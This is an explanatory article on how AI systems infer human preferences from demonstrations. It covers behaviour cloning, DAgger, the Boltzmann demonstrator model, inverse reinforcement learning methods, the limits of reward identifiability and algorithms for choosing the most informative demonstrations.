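# How people should demonstrate tasks to AI systems that learn their preferences

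## What demonstrations are and what a teaching protocol decides

In learning from demonstration, an AI system learns a skill, or estimates what people want, from recorded examples of people doing a task. Researchers also call it programming by demonstration, imitation learning or apprenticeship learning. The person giving the demonstration, called the demonstrator, can guide a robot arm through a movement or write an answer for a language model to imitate. The robot or model is called the learner. These methods suit tasks that are easier to show than to spell out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

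*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that has to bring cups down from a shelf to a kitchen table, with a laptop nearby. A person guides the arm by hand through the motion once or a few times, and the robot has to infer what the person wants from a record of where the arm went. The person may have kept the cup low to avoid spills, or because the low path was comfortable. The arm may have swung wide of the laptop on purpose or by accident. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a user carrying a mug of coffee minds the laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. A robot that assumes such a recording reflects everything the user cares about could learn that closeness to people hardly matters.

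### Situations, trajectories and rewards

A situation (most papers write "state") is everything relevant about the world at one instant, including where the arm, the cup, the laptop and the person are. An action is what the demonstrator or robot chooses to do next, such as moving the gripper slightly to the left. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them, so a demonstration of the carry is one trajectory. A policy is more general than a trajectory because it gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, including those that never came up while the person was guiding the arm.

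To talk about wishes one needs features, which are measurable properties of a situation or movement. The robot in Bobu and colleagues' example has three. One adds up the squared speeds along the path, as a measure of efficiency; another adds up the cup's distance from the table; the last is zero until the cup comes within a set radius of the laptop and then grows as the cup gets closer. A reward function turns features into a score for how much the person wants an outcome. In most of this literature it is a weighted sum:

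reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + w₃ × feature₃

A large negative weight on the laptop feature means the person strongly wants coffee kept away from the keyboard. (Bobu and colleagues write a cost to minimise, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.) Learning the person's preference then means estimating the weights, so the robot can learn only preferences that the listed features can express. If a person wants the cup kept away from their own body, no setting of these three weights can express that.

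### Copying the actions

The oldest use of a demonstration is to play it back. In *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2008), Billard, Calinon and colleagues trace manufacturers' interest in this method to the beginning of the 1980s, when factories wanted a cheaper alternative to tedious manual programming. An operator moved the robot arm by remote control while the system recorded positions and forces. Software then divided the recording into subgoals and connected them with simple point-to-point moves. Because human movements vary, engineers later merged several demonstrations into "if-then" rules about relations such as "close-to" or "in contact", and then used machine learning for the same purpose.

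The standard modern version is behaviour cloning. Training uses each demonstrated situation as an input and the action taken there as the correct output, and adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. Language models trained on written answers learn this way too. The procedure has no reward function, so the learner has no representation of why the arm swung wide of the laptop.

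Its best-known weakness is compounding error, in which the learner's mistakes lead it into situations where it is likely to make more. Training covers only the situations that the demonstrator visited. If the robot's hand closes on the cup slightly off-centre, the cup hangs at an angle that no demonstrator produced. The robot's next action is then partly a guess, which can lead to a situation even less like the demonstrations.

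*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how many mistakes a learner makes when it imitates demonstrations. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations demonstrated, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be εT. But one mistake can lead the learner into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it may get every remaining step wrong. A first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and can cause up to T wrong steps, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 wrong steps instead of 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the task's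 length.

Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), has the expert teach in the situations the learner gets itself into. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation that comes up, those pairs are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. Errors then grow roughly in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. In the kitchen example, the person lets the arm drift towards the laptop and then shows it the way back.

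Compounding error is a bigger problem for physical movement than for text or board games. With discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, it grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions it can grow exponentially. This holds for every algorithm that learns a simple, smooth policy from the recordings alone, even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. Robot builders can avoid the problem with policies that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") or with diffusion policies, which generate movements by refining random noise. The paper also shows that plain behaviour cloning is safe if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations,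 which a demonstrator can arrange.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the policy and the amount of data. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), six variants of cloning that predict one action at a time succeeded on only 0.5% to 9.8% of trials, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) suggests that compounding error is a major factor only at the smallest data scale, 100 demonstrations, and a secondary one above that. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that generated recoveries starting from failed attempts raised the success rate at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%, but also that the main policy closed most such gaps unaided as training went on. More data therefore seems to reduce the problem considerably. But all of this evidence concerns how well robots carry out tasks. It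 doesn't show whether any learner picked up a preference, because a robot can deliver the cup while skimming the laptop.

### Asking what the actions were for

The other way to use a demonstration is as evidence about the person's aims. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace this idea to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked how to recover an objective from behaviour that is optimal for it. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for AI as finding the reward function an agent was optimising, given a record of what it did and sensed and a model of its surroundings. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, supplied the first methods. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward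 that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for good behaviour under a given reward.

Ng and Russell had two motives, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026): to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that behave successfully. They also argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. In the kitchen, if somebody moves the laptop to the other end of the table, a cloned policy depends on its training data having included something similar. A robot that has inferred "stay clear of the laptop, keep the cup low" can plan a new path using the same reward weights.

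Demonstrations leave the reward function ambiguous. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward function that gives every situation the same score makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Less trivial alternatives cause more trouble. If the arm kept low and also kept clear of the laptop, the recording fits a person who cares about the table, a person who cares about the laptop, and anyone in between. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that scores the observed behaviour as far as possible above the alternatives. This rule breaks ties but adds no information about the person. That information has to come from the demonstrations, and so depends on how someone arranged them.

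### The choices in a demonstration protocol

A demonstration protocol is the set of rules for how people give demonstrations and how the learner interprets them. Robotics researchers were early to identify some of the questions these rules must answer. Billard and colleagues organise their field around what to imitate, how, when and whom, and remark that "who" and "when" had so far gone largely unexplored. A protocol for learning preferences has to settle at least the following questions.

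- Who demonstrates. It could be the owner of the kitchen, a hired operator who handles the arm better but has no stake in the laptop, or several people who disagree about how near is too near.
- In which situations. If the laptop sits at the left edge of the table every time, no recording can separate "avoid the laptop" from "keep to the right". The protocol also decides whether people demonstrate only from a tidy start or, as in DAgger, from the learner's own mistakes.
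- With what instructions. "Put the cup on the table" and "show the robot how you like cups carried" may draw different movements out of the same person.
- Through what interface. The person might guide the arm by hand, steer it remotely, wear a data glove or perform in front of a camera. Billard, Calinon and Dillmann (2016), in *Learning From Humans*, stress the importance of choosing this channel well. A clumsy one adds wobbles that the learner may read as wishes.
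- How many times. Early work on programming by demonstration already held that the number of examples must match the generality one hopes for, and let users add examples where the robot's coverage was thin.
- What the learner assumes about the person. The software may take the demonstrator for a flawless performer, an error-prone one, or somebody who is deliberately trying to teach.

The demonstrator usually doesn't see the assumption at the end of this list, because it is in the learner's code. It still affects the result as much as anything the person does. The same wobble near the laptop is strong evidence of the person's preferences if the learner assumes they perform flawlessly, but almost no evidence if it assumes they are careless.

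### The Boltzmann model of the demonstrator

Ng and Russell's algorithms took the observed behaviour to be optimal. People guiding a robot arm with many joints rarely manage that, and a learner that insists on optimality has to explain every slip as a preference. Most later work uses the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

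Here "value" is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose the person can steer the cup around the laptop, with a value of 2, or straight over it, with a value of 1. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and goes around half the time. At β = 1 they go around about 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. As β grows without limit, the probability of a mistake approaches zero. At any β above 0, mistakes that lose more value are less likely. The learner uses the formula in reverse. It calculates how probable the recorded actions would have been under each candidate set of weights,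 then assigns more probability to the weights that make those actions more likely.

The Boltzmann distribution is a sensible default when all we know about a person is that their choices earn a certain satisfactory amount of reward on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves that it is then the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that it adds no further assumptions, and that β is lower the further the person falls short of the best possible result. The proof doesn't establish whether people's actual mistakes follow this curve, which is an empirical question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the distribution as the standard model of human decisions, usually with a fixed β.

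From here on, β means the rationality parameter, whatever notation the original paper used. Ghosal and colleagues note that some authors write α for this parameter and others use its inverse, 1/β. Many leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues use β for the probability that the expert controls the robot while it collects data.

A value of β also means little by itself. Doubling every weight in the reward function and halving β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so two studies can compare their values of β only if both fix the overall size of the weights. Bobu and colleagues fix it and have the robot estimate β together with the weights. They tested this on three demonstrations of carrying a cup. After a simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot settled on the right weights and the highest available β. After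 a real person demonstrated the same thing, it found the same weights, but with a lower β and less certainty. The third demonstration was also simulated and perfect, but it showed the cup being kept away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. A low estimate of β can therefore come from an imprecise demonstration or from a preference that the robot has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when its features are rich enough to explain almost any single demonstration.

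## How a reward function is inferred from demonstrations

Every IRL method needs a rule that links reward functions to behaviour, such as the Boltzmann model, and a way to choose among the many reward functions that fit a recording. Most also need a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. Many use a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

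### Treating the behaviour as optimal

The first of Ng and Russell's three algorithms takes the demonstrator's complete policy and a model of the environment, and returns a reward for each situation. It assumes that the policy is optimal. In every situation, then, the demonstrated action must lead to next situations that are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. The reward of the present situation drops out of this comparison, because the person receives it whatever they do next. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the algorithm's constraint this way:

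(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a

R is the list of rewards, and I is the identity matrix. P* holds the probabilities of each next situation under the demonstrated policy, and Pₐ holds the probabilities under action a. Multiplying R by (I − γP*)⁻¹ adds up the discounted rewards that follow each situation under the demonstrated policy.

These inequalities are linear in R, so linear programming, a standard technique, can search for rewards that satisfy all of them. To choose among these rewards, the algorithm maximises the total margin between the demonstrated actions and the next-best ones (Brown University lecture, 2024). It also caps the size of each reward and adds a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero.

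The second algorithm replaces the table of rewards with weighted features, so it can handle environments with too many situations to list. The third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is all that a person demonstrating a task could provide.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

A learner can perform about as well as the demonstrator without finding the right reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A policy's feature expectations are the total amounts of each feature it accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals. So if the learner's totals are close to the demonstrator's, the two policies have nearly the same value under any weights of limited size, including the true ones.

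1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations. Pick a random policy and calculate its totals too.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

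The algorithm produces a set of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or the software can choose among them at random, in proportions that bring the average feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. The number of demonstrations that guarantees this grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the features can't quite express the true reward, performance falls in proportion to the approximation error.

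Abbeel and Ng tried the method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced all five. In one style, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars. In another, the driver kept to the middle lane and drove into any cars in the way. In both recordings, the car was colliding with others 6% of the time. The algorithm gave collisions a larger positive weight than any lane for the first style, but a weight near zero for the second, where it gave the middle lane a large one. These weights fit the driver's intentions, but the theory guarantees only how well the learned policy performs, not that the weights are correct, and the experiment had no true reward to check them against.

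### Assigning a probability to each reward

Two minutes of driving can be weak evidence for any particular set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a probability for every candidate reward function instead of settling on one. Their method takes recorded pairs of situations and actions, a model of the environment, a value of β and a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before any demonstration. Bayes' rule combines them:

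P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(reward) × P(action 1 | reward) × P(action 2 | reward) × …

Each action's probability comes from the Boltzmann model, and the recording doesn't have to cover every situation.

Suppose a robot watches someone walk home. The walker can cross a garden in 3 minutes or go round it in 5. The robot considers two reward functions. One has no penalty for crossing the garden, and the other has a penalty equivalent to 4 extra minutes of walking, perhaps because the walker wants to spare the flowers. The robot starts by giving each a probability of one half.

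| Candidate | Value of crossing | Value of going round | Chance of going round, β = 1 | Chance of going round, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to cross | −3 | −5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Costly to cross | −7 | −5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The walker goes round. With β = 1, the probability that crossing is costly becomes

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

With β = 1, a second walk round raises the probability to 0.98. With β = 0.25, one walk gives only 0.62, because a careless walker might well have gone round anyway. Each walk round multiplies the odds by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 at β = 1 and 1.6 at β = 0.25. A robot that assumes β = 0.25 needs four walks to reach 0.88.

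Real problems have too many candidate reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change, which it accepts with a probability that depends on how likely the old and new functions are. After many steps, the functions it has visited approximate the full distribution. Each proposal changes the value of every action, and recalculating those values is slow. PolicyWalk therefore keeps the current best policy and revises it only when a proposal makes some other action better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a successor, ValueWalk, that samples the values of actions and computes the rewards from them.

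To act on this distribution, the robot can follow the best policy for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy minimises expected policy loss, where policy loss is the true reward the robot loses by acting on what it inferred. At a probability of 0.62, the average penalty for crossing is about 2.5 minutes. Adding the 3-minute walk gives about 5.5 minutes, compared with 5 for going round, so the robot should already go round.

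Researchers have disagreed about whether to use the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prefer it because the distribution usually has several peaks, and the highest peak may not represent the rest. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the single most probable reward function and show that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same scheme. Ng and Russell's algorithm is one of them. When the policy is fully known and optimal, it returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours values near zero.

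Ramachandran and Amir tested averaging on random environments with up to 1,000 situations. It gave smaller errors than Ng and Russell's algorithm in both the rewards and the resulting policies. The demonstrators were simulated agents that either had not finished learning or planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Scoring whole paths

Many different policies, or random mixtures of them, can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated totals and is otherwise as random as possible. It has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, applied to whole trajectories:

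P(trajectory) = exp(w · f) / Z(w)

Here f is the list of the trajectory's feature counts, w · f is its total reward, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories. This version applies when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues also multiply by the probability of the outcomes that occurred, which is an approximation.

The inputs are the demonstrations, the features and a model of the environment, and the output is a set of weights together with the distribution they imply. Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment, is simple:

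gradient = demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts under the current weights

Suppose the walker crosses the garden on two walks out of ten, and each minute of walking always lowers the reward by 1. With no penalty for crossing, the model predicts crossing on 88% of walks. The gradient for the garden feature is 0.2 − 0.88 = −0.68, so its weight falls until the model also predicts 20%, where the penalty for crossing equals that of about 3.4 minutes of walking. If the walker never crosses, the gradient stays negative and the estimated penalty grows without limit, unless the training method restrains large weights, as Ziebart and colleagues' method does.

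The hard part is computing the expected counts, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. To avoid listing every path, the algorithm first runs a backward pass from the destination to compute the probability of each action in each situation. It then runs a forward pass from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each situation, which give the expected total of each feature.

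Ramachandran and Amir score actions instead of whole paths, which can give different predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead home and two of them share their first stretch. A model that scores paths gives each route a probability of one third. A model that scores actions splits the first choice evenly, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. When there is only one choice, as in the garden, both models give the same predictions.

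Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the network's more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features, covering properties such as speed, number of lanes and type of turn. On 7,403 trips held out of training, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.3% for the action model, 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gains are statistically significant but modest, and they are gains in predicting routes. A driver might take a road out of habit, and the method would count that as a preference for the road's features.

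### Training a classifier to compare behaviour

These methods need a lot of computation for a robot with many joints, because most of them solve a reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changes. Adversarial methods train the reward and the policy together, and the robot can practise in its environment without a model of how the environment works. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's second step. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes their reward function as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from every policy found so far.

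The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon (2016). The learner acts, and a neural network is trained to distinguish its situations and actions from the demonstrated ones. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that the network classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's, and the cycle repeats. Ho and Ermon prove that IRL with an unrestricted reward, followed by reinforcement learning, yields a policy that takes each action in each situation exactly as often as the demonstrator. GAIL aims for an approximate match because a few demonstrations don't cover most situations. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes GAIL's objective as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, while keeping the policy fairly random.

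GAIL outputs a policy. If training fully succeeds, the classifier cannot tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's and gives every action a probability of one half, so it no longer ranks actions. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the classifier unsuitable as a reward. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) also does not class GAIL fully as IRL.

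Fu and colleagues recover a reward by fixing the form of the classifier. Their method, AIRL, calculates the probability D that an action came from a demonstration as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's own policy takes action a in situation s. The software already knows this number, so it has to learn only f. When D settles at one half, exp(f) equals π(a|s), and f still shows which actions are better. Fu and colleagues then split f into two parts:

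f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first term, g, is the estimated reward. The other two terms, which involve the current situation s and the next one, s′, are meant to absorb a particular kind of ambiguity.

### What perfect data cannot settle

Even unlimited, flawless demonstrations are consistent with several reward functions. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step also leaves it unchanged if the task goes on indefinitely, because every policy gains the same amount. In a task that ends, the constant can change the best policy. For example, a bonus of 2 for every minute of walking would favour the longer route.

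A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Give every situation an arbitrary number Φ, its potential, with zero for the end of the task, and replace the reward of each step with

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

The added terms cancel over a whole trajectory, except for the potential of the starting point, which no action can change. Suppose the garden has a potential of 4, everywhere else has 0, and there is no discounting. The new reward adds 4 for stepping into the garden and subtracts 4 for stepping out. Crossing the garden is worth the same as before, so the walker behaves the same way.

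Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom remains when a learner knows the demonstrator's exact probability of every action. They assume a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to a version of the Boltzmann model. They prove that one can assign any value at all to each situation and find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

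reward(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next situation)

Here π is the demonstrator's policy, and v is the arbitrary assignment of values. The values can be arbitrary because the behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function. In an environment with 100 situations and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one free per situation. The behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from where the action leads.

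Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the analysis to rewards that also depend on an action's outcome, and to several models of the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are best, so any reward that keeps them best will fit. If the walker always goes round the garden, the penalty for crossing it could be anything above 2 minutes. A Boltzmann demonstrator reveals more, because how often they make a worse choice depends on how much worse it is. This is why we could infer a penalty of 3.4 minutes from two crossings in ten.

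Skalse and colleagues prove that, when β is known, Boltzmann behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. The learner can also determine the reward's scale, but not if it has to estimate β as well. A demonstrator who makes mistakes can therefore reveal more about the reward than a perfect one, provided the mistakes occur with the probabilities the Boltzmann model predicts. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's demonstrations rarely fit the model exactly, and systematic biases would distort the inferred reward.

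### Using the reward in the same environment or a new one

This ambiguity matters little if the robot only has to do the same task in the same place. All the rewards that remain after perfect Boltzmann data share the same best policies, so the robot can plan with any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most kinds of preference data, as long as the environment is fixed and the robot finds an optimal policy. If the robot's policy is not optimal, the choice of reward starts to matter, because two rewards with the same best policies may still rank the other policies differently.

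The behaviour that earns the most reward can change in a new environment, even when the rewards stay the same. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that models fitted to people's decisions under one policy change when the policy does.

The first uses shaping. Suppose the walker's true reward for crossing the garden is −4, equivalent to 4 minutes of walking, and the robot has learned the shaped reward, with its bonus of 4 for entering the garden and its penalty of 4 for leaving. The robot has attached the bonus to the action of going through the garden gate. Then a builder moves a fence, and the gate now opens onto a lane that takes 7 minutes to walk. Under the learned reward, the lane is worth 4 − 7 = −3, because the robot collects the bonus at the gate and never incurs the penalty for leaving the garden. Going round is still worth −5, so the robot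 takes the lane and loses two minutes. Fu and colleagues make the general point that when a reward depends on the situation and the action, the shaping terms cancel only as long as each action leads where it used to.

The second uses S′-redistribution. A robot carries a cup of coffee across a kitchen and spills it one time in ten. The person assigns 0 to a safe arrival and −10 to a spill, so the route is worth −1 on average. A learned reward of −2 for a safe arrival and +8 for a spill gives the same average, so no demonstration in that kitchen could rule it out. On a slippery floor, where the robot spills half the time, the route is worth −5 on average under the person's reward and +3 under the learned one.

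Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed. For any average reward one chooses, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives such actions that average. The data therefore offer no guarantee against a perverse reward, but the theorem doesn't predict that a learner will pick one, since priors and restricted features rule many of them out. The theorem also applies only to rewards that depend on the outcome of an action.

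Fu and colleagues restrict the reward further, so that g depends only on the present situation. Going through the gate then can't carry a bonus of its own. They prove that their method recovers the true reward up to a constant if the outcome of each action is certain, the true reward also depends only on situations, and the environment meets a technical condition. In their experiments, AIRL did about as well as GAIL in the original environment and far better once the environment had changed. Because the demonstrations came from policies trained on a known reward, they could compare the learned reward directly with the true one in small test environments. However, the restriction excludes preferences about actions themselves, such as wanting to avoid effort.

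More varied demonstrations can also remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if people with the same reward function act in two environments, or with two discount factors, that differ enough, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The difference is large enough if any two assignments of values that could account for the same behaviour in both cases include at least one that gives every state the same value. Environments usually differ enough if actions have sufficiently varied effects. With real recordings, the environments should differ by a comfortable margin, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in estimating how often people take each action can cause large errors in the reward.

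## Choosing the situations and examples that teach the most

Two flawless demonstrations can differ in how much a learner can infer from them. Brown and Niekum (2019) illustrate this in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a grid of two rows of three cells. The top-left cell is the goal, where the task ends. The cell to its right is grey and all the others are white. Cells of the same colour have the same reward, so the learner has only two weights to estimate, w₀ for white and w₁ for grey. The demonstrator always takes the best route. Under the true weights, this means avoiding the grey cell even from the top-right corner, where going around it takes four moves instead of two.

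Suppose the demonstrator starts in the bottom row and goes round the grey cell to the goal, although a route through the grey cell would have been just as short. The learner can infer that neither colour has a positive reward, because otherwise the demonstrator would have stayed on the grid to collect more reward. It can also infer that grey is no better than white. But all the cells could still be worth the same, and a learner that settles on equal weights will walk straight through the grey cell when it starts in the top-right corner.

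A demonstration that starts in that corner rules this out. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four-move route is at least as good as the two-move route only if

w₁ ≤ 2.539 × w₀

so entering the grey cell must cost at least two and a half times as much as entering a white one. Together with w₀ ≤ 0, this is everything the demonstrator's complete policy implies about the weights. One demonstration from the right corner therefore teaches as much as demonstrations from every cell.

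### What a demonstration rules out

A learner that trusts the demonstrator can conclude that each demonstrated action was at least as good as every alternative. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each alternative gives one inequality:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, a is the action demonstrated in situation s, and b is an alternative. μ(s, a) is the list of discounted feature totals that the demonstrator would collect on average by taking action a in situation s and then following their usual policy. This is Ng and Russell's optimality condition, written in terms of features.

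Each possible list of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. An inequality of this kind divides the space along a flat boundary through zero and keeps one side, called a half-space. The weights that fit a set of demonstrations are the points in all of its half-spaces. Brown and Niekum also define this region for a complete policy, using every situation and every alternative, and call it the policy's behavioural equivalence class. Adding demonstrations can shrink the learner's region, but never to less than the region for the complete policy.

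The aim of teaching is to reach that region, or get close enough to it, with as few demonstrations as possible. Brown and Niekum state this as a machine teaching problem. In machine learning the data are given and the software looks for a good model, whereas in machine teaching the desired model is given and the software looks for good data:

minimise the number of demonstrations, subject to policy loss ≤ ε

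If the true weights in the six-cell grid are −1 for white and −4 for grey, the learner with equal weights scores about −5.4 from the top-right corner instead of −4.1, a policy loss of 1.3. The bound ε can be zero, and the amount of teaching can be measured in trajectories or single actions.

There are usually too many possible sets of demonstrations to try them all. In a grid of 81 cells with one candidate demonstration per cell, there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets, and each would require solving an inverse reinforcement learning problem.

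### Shrinking the volume of possible rewards

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first algorithm for this kind of teaching. The algorithm measures the learner's uncertainty by the volume of the region of weights that still fit the demonstrations.

1. Calculate the best policy from the true weights.
2. Draw many random lists of weights. The share of them that fit the demonstrations chosen so far is an estimate of the remaining volume.
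3. For each possible starting point, generate the trajectory that the best policy would follow and estimate how much volume it would remove.
4. Add the trajectory that removes the most, and repeat until the volume falls below a chosen threshold.

Choosing the best next demonstration each time doesn't always give the best set, but Cakmak and Lopes prove that the resulting set is at least 63% as good as the best one by their measure.

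They ran it on four navigation tasks with three features each. In one, a robot could reach its target over dark terrain or by a longer route over light terrain, and dark terrain carried a higher penalty. The algorithm chose a single demonstration that started near the point where the two routes were almost equally good. The garden from the previous section shows why such points are informative. When the walker went round even though it took 2 extra minutes, that showed only that the penalty for crossing was at least 2. If the walker still goes round when it takes 3.9 extra minutes, but crosses when it takes 4.1, the penalty must be between 3.9 and 4.1.

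Cakmak and Lopes compared these choices with demonstrations that started at random points but still followed the best path. To reach similar performance, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations with random starts in the two tasks with a single target, and about 8 times as many in the two tasks with a pair of targets.

### Covering every constraint

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), lists the inequalities that define the complete policy's region, then looks for a small set of demonstrations that together give all of those inequalities. It does this without measuring volume.

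1. Calculate the best policy from the true weights, and the feature totals μ(s, a) for every situation and action.
2. Write down all the inequalities that the policy implies.
3. Delete the redundant ones. An inequality is redundant if the others already imply it, which linear programming can check.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from each possible starting point and record which of the remaining inequalities each one implies.
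5. Pick the candidate that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

In the six-cell grid, two inequalities remain after the third step, and the demonstration from the top-right corner covers both. The method assumes that demonstrations contain no errors and that the learner treats them as error-free, as Bayesian IRL does in the limit of a very large β.

Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random grids of 9 × 9 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was a state-action pair, meaning a single action in a single cell. They changed volume minimisation to stop when no further demonstration reduced the estimated volume. They also tested pairs picked at random from the best policy.

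| Method | Average number of pairs | Average policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 sampled weights | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| SCOT, keeping redundant inequalities | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

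Volume minimisation chose at most about half as many pairs as SCOT, but only because it stopped before it had taught the task. It stopped early partly because it estimates volume from random points. With eight features, the region of weights that still fit can become so thin that no sampled point falls inside it. The estimate is then zero, and the algorithm stops although many different rewards remain possible. Sampling more points delays this but takes much more computing time.

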